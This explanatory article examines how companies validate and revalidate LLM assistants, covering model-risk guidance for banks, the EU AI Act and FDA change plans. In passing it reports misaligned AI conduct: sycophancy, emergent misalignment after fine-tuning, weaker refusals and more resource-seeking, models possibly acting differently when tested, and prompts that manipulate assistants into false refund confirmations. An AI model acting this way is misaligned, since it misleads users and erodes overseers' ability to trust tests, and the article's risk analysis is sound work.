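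The researchers then checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download but many companies rent from a host. They found none in the 19 services that OpenAI hosted itself, but found one in a GPT-4o service hosted by Microsoft's Azure. They had no independent record of which services had changed. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't answer and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

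Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Customers of the others can compare the text of the replies. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) tested a monitor that does this every hour against five types of deliberate change. The monitor detected each change at the next check, except for a small reduction in temperature, the setting that controls randomness, which took 18 checks. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) uses token counts, since different models divide the same text into tokens differently. In its test, replacing GLM-5.3 with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini under the same label shifted the counts for a fixed set of prompts by between −7 and 23 tokens. This method would miss a change of weights if the new model divided text into tokens in the same way.

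A company cannot tell from a detected change whether its failure rate has moved. One of the 37 alarms probably came from a superficial change in how a service converted tokens into text. A monitor can also miss changes. Such a monitor tests the programming interface, and the 2026 changes to Claude Code lay outside it. If a fault misroutes 0.8% of requests, a monitor that sends one request an hour will reach the wrong server only about once in five days.

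### Further training, tools and memory

The company may also change the assistant itself, for example by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, such as past disputes that its staff resolved well. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reviews evidence that fine-tuning can affect behaviour unrelated to the examples. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that even harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. After Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humanity. The effect can be small. In Dickson's 2025 study of nine open models, training on insecure code raised the rate of such misaligned answers from 0.07% to 0.68%.

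The study's own experiment used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers. Its author, Jerry Kaplan, trained copies of the model on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He then asked the copies unrelated questions about whether they would decline chances to gain more resources or access than their task needed. The table shows how much each copy's rate of declining differed, in percentage points, from that of a copy trained only on correct medical advice. It also shows how often each copy gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

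| Share of harmful training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining extra resources, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −12.1 |
| Declining extra resources, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 7% |
| Harmful medical advice, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 54% |

The copy trained on data with 75% harmful answers gave harmful medical advice 42% of the time with reasoning off, but a few hundred tokens of reasoning made it look almost the same as the copy trained on correct answers. A company that validates a fine-tuned model with reasoning on and later turns reasoning off to save money could therefore be running a system with a very different failure rate.

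These results come from a small model trained on deliberately bad data. A telephone company's records of resolved disputes should be much less harmful. Training on correct medical advice alone had little effect on how often the model declined extra resources. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87% to 79%, but with only 35 such requests, the fall could be due to chance. The test could reliably detect only falls of at least about 11 to 23 percentage points in such comparisons, so it can't rule out that ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals.

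New tools can remove evidence the validation relied on. The strongest reason to believe the assistant would never wrongly alter an account was that it had no permission to alter accounts. If the company lets it issue refunds, that reason no longer holds, and the old test conversations can't be used to estimate how often it gets refunds wrong because they contain none. Zhao notes that an agent's tools and the outside services it uses can also change independently of the model.

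Memory undermines the way the assessors counted, because they started each test conversation afresh, with a simulated customer who was new to the assistant. With memory, a customer's tenth conversation depends on notes from the first nine, and the tests included no customer with such a history. OpenAI found that memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

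### New requests, new facts and people who adapt

The failure rate can rise even if nobody changes the assistant. If, as before, it fails seriously in 1% of disputes over duplicate charges and 8% of disputes over roaming fees, the overall rate exceeds the 2.5% limit once roaming disputes make up more than about 21% of the total. This might happen every August, when customers return from holiday. An assessor who sampled disputes only in March would not anticipate the rise.

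Williams and colleagues write that the conversations in their deployment simulation may stop resembling real use for reasons that include seasons, world events, new applications, new connections to outside software, and changes in privacy rules that alter which conversations a developer may study. People can also start using a service for different purposes. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year before. This change made the same flattery more serious, because flattery does more damage in a conversation about leaving a marriage than in one about a spreadsheet formula.

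People who want to exploit a system change its use deliberately. Suppose a certain phrasing makes the billing assistant falsely confirm a refund half the time, and one customer in 100,000 uses it by chance. This adds 0.0005 percentage points to the failure rate, and a test of 10,000 conversations would almost certainly miss it. If somebody posts the phrasing online and 2% of customers try it, the same weakness adds one percentage point. During the July 2025 incident, Elon Musk described Grok as "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget. A fix for one manipulative prompt also gives people a reason to look for another.

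Honest customers adapt too. They may learn to give the date and amount of a charge at the start, which makes their disputes easier to resolve. But after twenty correct answers, they may also stop checking the assistant's advice against their bill. Fewer customers would then notice wrong advice in time, even though the assistant gave it no more often than before. In the GPT-4o case, users also influenced the model itself, because OpenAI trained the next version on their ratings, which favoured agreeable answers.

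### How much behaviour varies over time

Measurements of deployed models show large changes over months, but not a steady decline. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name in the API. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider can point the same name at an updated model, so the result doesn't show whether the model or something around it had changed. Kirgis and colleagues also did not state how small a change their measurements could detect.

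Williams and colleagues have the most detailed figures. These are the rates, per 100,000 replies, at which four successive models produced some kinds of disallowed content in ChatGPT between August 2025 and March 2026:

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
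| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Help with non-violent wrongdoing fell with every new model, while hateful content more than tripled, then halved, then doubled. By March, a validation from August would have understated the hateful content and overstated the help with wrongdoing.

Each column describes a period of use as well as a model, so the researchers also compared weekly rates while a single model was in service. For the median category, the rate varied more within one deployment than between one model and the next. Above the 75th percentile, it varied more between models, and the largest changes coincided with a new model.

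The finding does not show that changes in users caused the variation within a deployment. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while each model was in service, which the researchers say confounds the comparison. Chance probably also contributed. The sample for GPT-5 averages some 14,000 conversations a week. At 5.6 cases per 100,000, a week's sample would contain on average fewer than one case of self-harm content, so the weekly rate would fluctuate even if nothing had changed. Common categories are much less affected.

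This variation makes it harder to decide which weeks to sample for validation. Williams and colleagues drew conversations from a long period, which covers more seasons and more kinds of request. They later concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts, because they are closer to what the new model will receive. For the billing assistant, disputes from the last few weeks before release would best match those its first customers bring, but the company would need disputes from the previous August to learn how well it handles holiday-season disputes.

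## Whether validation before release works as a risk control

If the company discovers in September that the billing assistant has been quoting an outdated late fee since July, the March validation did not protect the customers who were quoted that fee. It may still have protected others, for instance by keeping a worse version out of service in the spring. Its value as a control depends on which harms it can prevent and how reliably.

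Risk managers often sort controls by when they act. A preventive control stops a harmful event from happening, a detective control reveals that one has happened or is under way, and a corrective control limits or repairs the damage. The company has all three if the assistant lacks permission to change accounts, staff check a sample of conversations every day, and engineers can restore the previous version and refund customers who overpaid.

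Validation before release combines detection with prevention. Testing detects faults in a candidate version, and holding that version back prevents customers from encountering them. If managers release the version regardless of the results, testing still detects faults but doesn't protect customers from them.

### Authority, independence and lasting effect

Validation partly detected a problem with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 but didn't prevent its release, because OpenAI went ahead despite some expert testers' doubts. Validation is a stronger control if the company decides beforehand which results will stop a release and who has the authority to stop it.

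The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, call the scrutiny they want "effective challenge". Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) says it depends on incentives, competence and influence. If a competent validator has no influence, the model can go into use even after the validator finds a fault.

The supervisors warn that users are less likely to challenge a model's output when it gives them an advantage, and may think the risk is low because the results look good for the bank. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on closing disputes quickly has little reason to ask whether the assistant closes them too early. The guidance therefore prefers validators who neither build nor use the model. Developers and users may do some of the validation, but an independent party should review their work critically.

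Validation also protects customers only from faults in the versions and changes that go through it. A company that tests every new model but not every new system prompt would have let through the code update that restored old instructions to Grok in July 2025. Even for validated versions and changes, the evidence becomes less relevant as customers and tariffs change.

### How many bad versions get through

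Every release test passes some bad versions and rejects some good ones. If the rule for passing is fixed, the assessors can calculate how often each happens. Suppose the company requires 119 conversations without a serious failure. This is the smallest test that can support its 2.5% limit. A test of 1,000 conversations can support the same limit with up to 16 serious failures. The table shows how often versions of different quality would pass each test, assuming that the conversations are independent and match actual use and that the judge makes no mistakes.

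| True serious-failure rate | Passes 119 conversations, no failures | Passes 1,000 conversations, up to 16 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 55% | over 99% |
| 1% | 30% | 97% |
| 2.5% | 5% | 4% |
| 4% | 0.8% | almost never |

Both tests are good at stopping bad versions, but the small one also rejects 70% of versions with a failure rate of 1%, which is well within the limit. When a test rejects so many good versions, managers will be tempted to override its result or run it again. Repeating the test weakens it, because a version that fails in 4% of conversations has a 0.8% chance of passing the small test in one attempt but about a 7.5% chance of passing at least once in ten.

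Mistakes by the judge have a similar effect. If the judge catches only 60% of serious failures, the version with a 4% failure rate passes the small test 5.6% of the time, seven times as often as with a perfect judge.

Nobody can calculate a miss rate for the less formal parts of a validation, such as a search for hidden behaviour, but researchers can measure one by planting faults. In the AuditBench experiments, an AI agent with the best tool failed to identify the planted behaviour 42% of the time. A company could do this on a small scale by including a deliberately damaged version of the assistant in its tests and checking whether the assessors reject it.

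The same idea works for other controls. David Garcia-Lorite of the Spanish bank BBVA and Raúl Merino of the insurer VidaCaixa compare the probability of an undesirable outcome without a control, *P*₀, with the probability after adding it, *P*₁. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), they define the control's effectiveness as

*E* = 1 − *P*₁/*P*₀

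They tried this on a harmless task. They repeatedly asked a small Google model for the best music album ever and treated one answer, Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon*, as the undesirable outcome. At the lowest of three randomness settings, the model gave that answer in 90% of 50 runs. The control was a sentence added to the prompt:

| Added sentence | Share of undesirable answers | Effectiveness |
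|---|---|---|
| The album is overrated | 74% | 18% |
| I don't like Pink Floyd | 18% | 80% |
| I don't like the album | 0% | 100% |

An instruction can therefore be almost useless or very effective depending on its wording. The 100% effectiveness is also uncertain, because finding no cases in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%, which would make the effectiveness about 94%. In another experiment, the model had to classify a borrower's risk from rules in the prompt. Asking it to review or clarify its answer did not solve the problem and sometimes made the answers worse.

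### What US supervisors have asked of banks

The 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, never relied on a single validation. It said that model risk remains even after skilled modelling and robust validation, and that banks should therefore also limit how they use models and monitor their performance. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter that summarises the guidance for banks, lists three core elements of validation:

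- Evaluation of conceptual soundness examines whether the model's design makes sense and whether the evidence supports it.
- Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works as intended when products, clients or markets change, and that any new use is valid.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened, for example by testing its forecasts on a period that its developers did not use.

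The letter also asked banks to review each model at least once a year. If a bank could not use one of the main validation tools, for instance because it lacked data, managers had to pay more attention to the model's limitations and take steps such as restricting its use.

Conceptual soundness is the hardest element of validation to apply to a large language model, because nobody can trace the model's answers back to a design. Monitoring and outcomes analysis don't require understanding how the model works. For example, a bank can compare an assistant's answers about fees with its own price list.

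On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps all three elements. It says validation generally comes before first use, but allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validating it if the bank takes precautions such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. It sets no minimum frequency for reviews. It also accepts that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than examining a model's theory.

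That last change would have helped banks validate language models, but SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". According to a footnote, a bank should still use its own risk management to determine suitable controls for systems the guidance doesn't cover.

SR 26-2 is also weaker than the word "guidance" may suggest. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds the word "alone" to this promise. Supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

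The agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced SR 26-2, the OCC said the request would come "in the near future", but there was no clear sign of it by early December. Supervisors had nonetheless started to ask about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group of state bank regulators published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

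The OCC issued its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November. The title is the agency's new term for artificial intelligence, which it adopted after an executive order. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 leaves out. It bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication. The OCC explains that a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

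The OCC's framework separates measures that may prevent unsafe actions from those that detect failures, contain them and help banks recover. It places testing in another group, called assurance, which provides evidence that the other controls still work. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their model risk work to systems that change often or give varying answers. Examiners now have questions to ask about validating generative AI, but the framework sets no enforceable requirements, and the OCC has not told banks that they must validate it.

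### The dispute over Microsoft Copilot

Banks had already disagreed under SR 11-7 about whether to validate AI assistants. Most treated Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, as a productivity tool rather than a model, so they gave it to employees without validating it. At least two large banks, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, validated such assistants by default. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, an opinion article in the trade publication Risk.net, describes this split and favours continued validation.

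The productivity label had some basis in SR 11-7's definition of a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates. Copilot's summary of a meeting is not a quantitative estimate. But the guidance also said qualitative methods outside the definition should go through a rigorous control process. A bank could use the label to avoid formal validation, but it still needed some other control. The label is also a poor guide to how employees use the tool. A loan officer might ask for a summary of an applicant's accounts and base a lending decision on it.

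The head of AI at a large global bank, whom the article does not name, says, "You cannot validate a foundation model." Taken literally, this agrees with the usual definition of validation, which requires a stated use, because a foundation model has no single use. But the bank could still validate Copilot for summarising loan applications by collecting past applications, having experts mark the summaries and counting the serious omissions. Benthall and Clark also want validation built around what the model is used for.

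Krishan Kumar Sharma, a senior model risk manager at Citi, wants banks to classify both the generative system and the applications built on it as models, and to validate them before deployment. He concedes that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense and that the work cannot be as exhaustive as for a deterministic model. He thinks validation should identify risks such as invented facts so that the bank can choose other controls for them. He calls human review the most important of these controls, and he also wants employees to use a library of approved and validated prompts.

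The prompt library partly addresses the AI head's objection, because it replaces an open-ended assistant with a list of uses that someone can test. Standardizing the wording is worthwhile because, in Garcia-Lorite and Merino's test on borrowers, the same facts and rules produced different classifications depending on how the researchers phrased the question. The library cannot control which documents employees supply with an approved prompt, so the tests would still have to vary them. It would also remove some of the flexibility that makes an assistant useful.

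Neither side has published evidence about results. Sharma says he based his recommendation to treat these systems as models on real-time testing, but he withheld the findings as confidential. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs have shown that a large bank can put an assistant through validation, but not how many harmful uses this stopped or whether banks that skipped it had more failures. Garcia-Lorite and Merino's position seems the most defensible on current evidence. They consider exhaustive validation infeasible because people can express the same task in so many ways, but they recommend testing before release because it reduces uncertainty about foreseeable behaviour.

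### Breeden's argument for monitoring

Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, agrees that validation before release is necessary, but says that validating a model once offers "only a temporary guarantee of performance". He wants continuous monitoring to become the main control. His central reason is that generative models continuously adapt to new data, whereas conventional models have fixed parameters.

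This is wrong about ordinary language models, whose weights stay fixed between versions. Breeden's own advice on validation treats continuous updating as optional. If a model changed with every conversation, its validation would start going out of date immediately, and there would be no particular time to repeat it. Because versions change at definite times, a company that controls its configuration can test each new one before release. It can't do this when a provider changes a model without notice.

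Breeden's conclusion still holds without the premise, because prompts and customers' requests can change while the weights stay the same. He also notes that a model may fail on its first day because a customer asks something the validators did not expect. Nothing has changed in that case, but the test did not cover the request, and monitoring is one of the few ways to find that out.

Breeden heads Deep Future Analytics, the company that published the paper, and the paper recommends his own monitoring method. To use it, staff write a list of statements that must be true of an acceptable message, and a second language model checks sampled messages against each statement and passes doubtful ones to a person. His argument could still be right, but his interest in the method is a reason to want independent evidence that it catches failures.

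Monitoring also only detects problems. It protects later customers if someone acts on what it finds, and Breeden expects managers to resist switching off a system they depend on. He therefore wants banks to set limits in advance at which they will disconnect the model, and to keep a fallback ready, such as trained staff or a second model that already handles a small share of the work. Many banks seem far from having these arrangements. The figure in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) comes from a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software. A bank that can't stop a faulty model quickly has more reason to test it thoroughly before release.

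### Harm that nobody can undo

Suppose a bad version of the billing assistant fails seriously in 4% of conversations, handles 10,000 a day, and stays in service for three days before monitoring leads the company to remove it. By then it has failed seriously about 1,200 times. The company can write to customers who got wrong answers about fees and refund them, but it cannot take back a customer's new address once the assistant has given it to a violent former partner. For harms that cannot be undone, the company needs a control that acts before the first real conversation.

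OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within about a day of deciding to, because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of a release that cannot be undone. The developer can delete its own copy but not the copies that other people have downloaded. It also cannot monitor what those people do in private or make them install a safer version. If the model turns out to give useful help with a biological weapon, the developer could have prevented that only before publication.

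According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the framework from the OCC, a US bank supervisor, lists reversibility among the factors for judging how risky a use is and how closely a person should be involved.

A check before release is more necessary when the release can't be undone, but it is no more accurate. Published weights are especially hard to validate because the developer no longer controls the configuration. Downloaders can change the system prompt, remove the filters and train the model further, and even training on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. A useful test has to include versions that a determined person could make, not just the one the developer intends to publish. There is also no operational profile for people looking for harmful uses.

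A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by delaying the irreversible step of publishing the weights. It can first offer the model through its own servers, study how people use and attack it, and publish the weights later if the results justify it. The developer then gets evidence from real use while it can still withdraw the model, though that evidence won't show everything people could do with their own copies. The billing company can likewise start by giving the assistant to a small group of customers and requiring human approval for refunds. SR 26-2 similarly suggests limits on a model that a bank has to use before validation is complete.

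### When a pass makes people less careful

A validation can leave customers worse off if the company drops another protection because of it. Suppose staff read the assistant's replies before customers see them and catch three quarters of a bad version's serious failures. The company then introduces a release test and considers ending the staff review. The table shows how much of the harm from bad versions would reach customers, compared with having neither control.

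| Controls in place | Release test misses 5% of bad versions | Release test misses 40% of bad versions |
|---|---|---|
| Staff review only | 25% | 25% |
| Release test only | 5% | 40% |
| Both | 1.25% | 10% |

The last row assumes that staff are as good at catching failures from bad versions that pass the test as from bad versions that don't. Replacing the review with the test helps if the test misses a smaller share than the review, and otherwise does harm. But the company may believe it is in the first column when it is in the second. The calculated miss rate of 5% for a version exactly at the limit holds only if the test matches actual use and the judge catches every failure. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the miss rate would be higher, and the results would not show it.

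It is hard to say how often people relax other controls after a successful validation. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model, which the University of Michigan later found much less accurate than Epic had reported. So a weak tool had both a favourable validation and wide use, but that is not evidence that doctors watched their patients less closely because of it.

The risk of false assurance therefore calls for care about what a pass permits, but it doesn't justify releasing a model untested. Sharma's approach helps because his validators give a verdict and also report weaknesses that other controls must cover. For the billing assistant, the validators might report that the test included too few roaming disputes to support the 2.5% limit for them. The company could then release the assistant for disputes over duplicate charges and have a person read every reply about roaming.

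## Which changes require a new validation

Suppose the company releases the billing assistant to handle disputes over duplicate charges, and in May its provider brings out a new model. The March validation covered only the old one. The company needs a rule for deciding which changes require a new validation, because repeating the whole validation after every change would mean testing for much of the year, while never repeating it would soon leave the company relying on evidence about a system it no longer runs.

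US bank guidance largely leaves each bank to decide which changes require a new validation, but other rules are more specific. Under the EU's AI Act, the answer depends on how a change affects the system's compliance or purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a list of future changes when it reviews a medical device. Developers of the most capable general models have used triggers such as new capabilities, more computing power or the passing of time.

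### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. These include safety components of some regulated products and systems intended for listed purposes in eight areas, such as recruitment and education. Before marketing such a system, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

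A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that this is a change made after the system is on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or change its intended purpose.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

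Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private provider that markets a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without a conformity assessment, as long as it does not change the design significantly. This gives the provider a reason to postpone improvements as well as risky changes.

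### Finding out whether a change matters

The definition is hard to apply to an opaque model. When the company replaces the model behind its assistant, nobody can tell from the design whether the new one will be less accurate. The company has to test it to find out, which means doing much of a new validation before it knows whether the law requires one.

Under the definition, a change must affect compliance to count as substantial, so a provider could argue that nothing substantial had happened until somebody found a problem. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, uses the wider phrase "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. On that reading, almost any change of language model would qualify.

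Schnurr shows that many ordinary changes fall between the two. In his example, a retailer uses a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer might start using it for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying model. Each change could alter who gets a job, but Schnurr doesn't find a clear answer for any of them.

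Schnurr wants the European Commission to publish criteria for substantial modification, lists of changes that do and do not count, and numerical thresholds where possible. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on the subject in June 2026. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a series supported by members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Such companies have an interest in a predictable and fairly narrow definition, though the problem he describes is clear from the legal text.

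When a modified product needs a new assessment, manufacturers don't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected, according to the Commission's "Blue Guide" to EU product rules, which Schnurr cites. If an engineer replaces a machine's guard rail, the old electrical tests still count. With a language model, the engineer may not know which aspects are unaffected. An instruction to give shorter answers could make the billing assistant leave out a deadline, or it could leave the advice unchanged.

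In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs and Kuch criticise the Act for relying on procedures from older product laws. They argue that the resulting classification gives too little weight to risks specific to AI, and they question whether several of the procedures suit AI systems.

### Changes planned in advance

For systems that continue to learn after they are put on the market, the Act explicitly states that changes the provider determined and assessed beforehand are not substantial modifications. An ordinary language model does not learn between versions, so this exception hardly helps the company. But the general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned, and this exclusion might cover an upgrade to a new model.

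How much this permits depends on how broad a provider's plan may be. If a provider could simply write "we will adopt newer models as they appear", it could avoid reassessment indefinitely. A plan that names the kind of model, the tests it must pass and the highest acceptable failure rate would give much better grounds for relying on the first assessment. Schnurr points out that providers have a strategic choice, because a broad first assessment costs more but leaves less to reassess later.

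A planned change to one system can still cause problems in another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to raise the alarm if a patient gets worse afterwards. The second system uses tighter alarm thresholds for patients whom the first rates as high-risk. The first system's provider then carries out a planned recalibration, which makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores calibrated differently from those in its own validation, so its alarms may become less reliable although nobody has changed it. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

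The Act relies on monitoring to catch such cases. *Article 72*, as amended and published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

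### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device since the end of 2022. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without asking for a new review each time. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

1. A description of the modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
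2. A modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users.
3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that detects fractures in X-ray images, and plans to retrain it on images from two more types of scanner. The protocol might require the new version to find at least 92% of fractures in a fixed set of test images, and to do no worse than the old version on the original scanners. If it fails either test, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan. A version that also looked for tumours would need a fresh review even if it passed every test, because a plan generally has to keep the device within its intended use.

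The plan avoids some of the uncertainty in the EU definition. Because it already names the change and the result the change must achieve, the manufacturer doesn't have to argue after each change about whether it was substantial. An outside body has also judged whether the plan is reasonable, whereas under the AI Act, providers assess most systems on the list of high-risk purposes themselves.

The approach suits a manufacturer that controls its own model and makes a few specific changes. A company that rents a language model can't describe the next version in advance, because it doesn't know what the provider will change or when. It could still set the tests beforehand and treat the new model as a black box that has to pass them. But it would then rely on the tests to reveal every important difference, including differences in behavior that nobody thought to measure.

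The FDA has been considering generative AI separately. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts whose advice does not bind the agency, discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and those intended for mental health in November 2025. A chatbot for patients, for example, can receive any question in any words, so its manufacturer can't test a new version on a fixed set of cases as fully as it can test fracture software on a set of X-ray images.

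### Triggers for the most capable models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general models, need rules that don't depend on a single intended use. One approach is to measure how much a model has improved. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy required the company to repeat its full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. A model met that standard after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar work. Anthropic has since replaced that policy with one that relies more on regular risk reports.

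A compute threshold is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to whether a model's behavior has changed. It probably would not have triggered a new validation for the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which was not a major advance in capability, and it would not trigger one for a small amount of fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covered changes in how a model is deployed. A significant change, such as publishing the weights or allowing customers to fine-tune the model, could call for a new assessment if the earlier reports no longer reasonably applied. The same weights can become more dangerous in a different setting, but under the framework the developer decides which changes are significant.

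The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines several triggers. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the largest and most capable ones. Providers that sign it agree to assess these risks before marketing a model and to run lighter evaluations at set points, which they may define by time, computing power or stage of development. They must update their report on a model when they have reason to think their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools, serious incidents and a material change in how people use the model. For their most capable models, they must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

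Signing the code is voluntary. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but only those standards give a provider a legal presumption of compliance.

### The billing assistant under each set of rules

None of these regimes would require the company to revalidate its assistant. Answering questions about telephone bills is not among the AI Act's high-risk purposes, and the assistant is not a medical device. The code of practice may bind the model's provider, but not a company that rents the model. The code also addresses systemic risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so an evaluation under it would not test the assistant's answers about late fees.

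The table shows what would happen if the first two regimes covered the assistant, and what the code would require of the model's provider.

| Change | AI Act, if high-risk | FDA plan, if a medical device | Code of practice, for the model's provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | New assessment if unplanned and compliance is affected | No new review if the plan lists it and it passes the tests | Assessment before release, or an updated report after a material change |
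| New system prompt | Same test as for a new model | Same test as for a new model | Normally none, since the prompt belongs to the company |
| New customer group | New assessment if it changes the intended purpose | New review if it goes beyond the intended use | None, unless use of the model as a whole changes materially |
| Same customers bring different disputes | No new assessment, but monitoring may notice | No new review, but monitoring or complaints may reveal it | None, unless use of the model as a whole changes materially |

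Under the rules, a new model version is the change least likely to be missed, because it has a date and a name. A new prompt is easier to overlook, because someone has to notice that an edited sentence might count as a relevant change. Schnurr includes revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that can alter a system's risk, along with different filters and weaker human oversight.

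The new customer group could matter more than either. Suppose the company opens the assistant to small businesses, which have several lines on one bill and ask about tax. If the assistant fails seriously in 1.5% of conversations with private customers and 7% of those with businesses, the overall rate passes the 2.5% limit once businesses account for more than about 18% of conversations. The company might still decide that no rule requires a new validation, because the software is the same and its stated purpose is still to handle billing disputes.

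The last row is harder still, because if roaming disputes double in August, nobody has made a decision that could trigger a review. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification requires a change to the system, and here the system hasn't changed. The code of practice does count a material change in use, but its signatories look at a model with perhaps millions of users and would not notice one telephone company's customers. The company has to set its own trigger, such as revalidating if roaming disputes exceed 15% of the total.

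A new task can also make the assistant a high-risk system under the AI Act. Suppose a manager asks it to judge whether customers can afford to pay for a phone in instalments. The Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk purpose, so once the high-risk rules apply, the company would become the provider of a high-risk system and need a conformity assessment. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then share the system's known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that the system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

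An agent may take on a new task without anyone deciding that it should. Schnurr asks who is responsible when a general-purpose agent, connected to a company's systems, begins to contribute to a high-risk purpose that nobody deployed it for. The Commission's draft classification guidelines partly address this. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they extend the high-risk rules to connected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

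### Release pace and the cost of testing

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. A company that chose to adopt all four would have had to test a new model about every 12 days.

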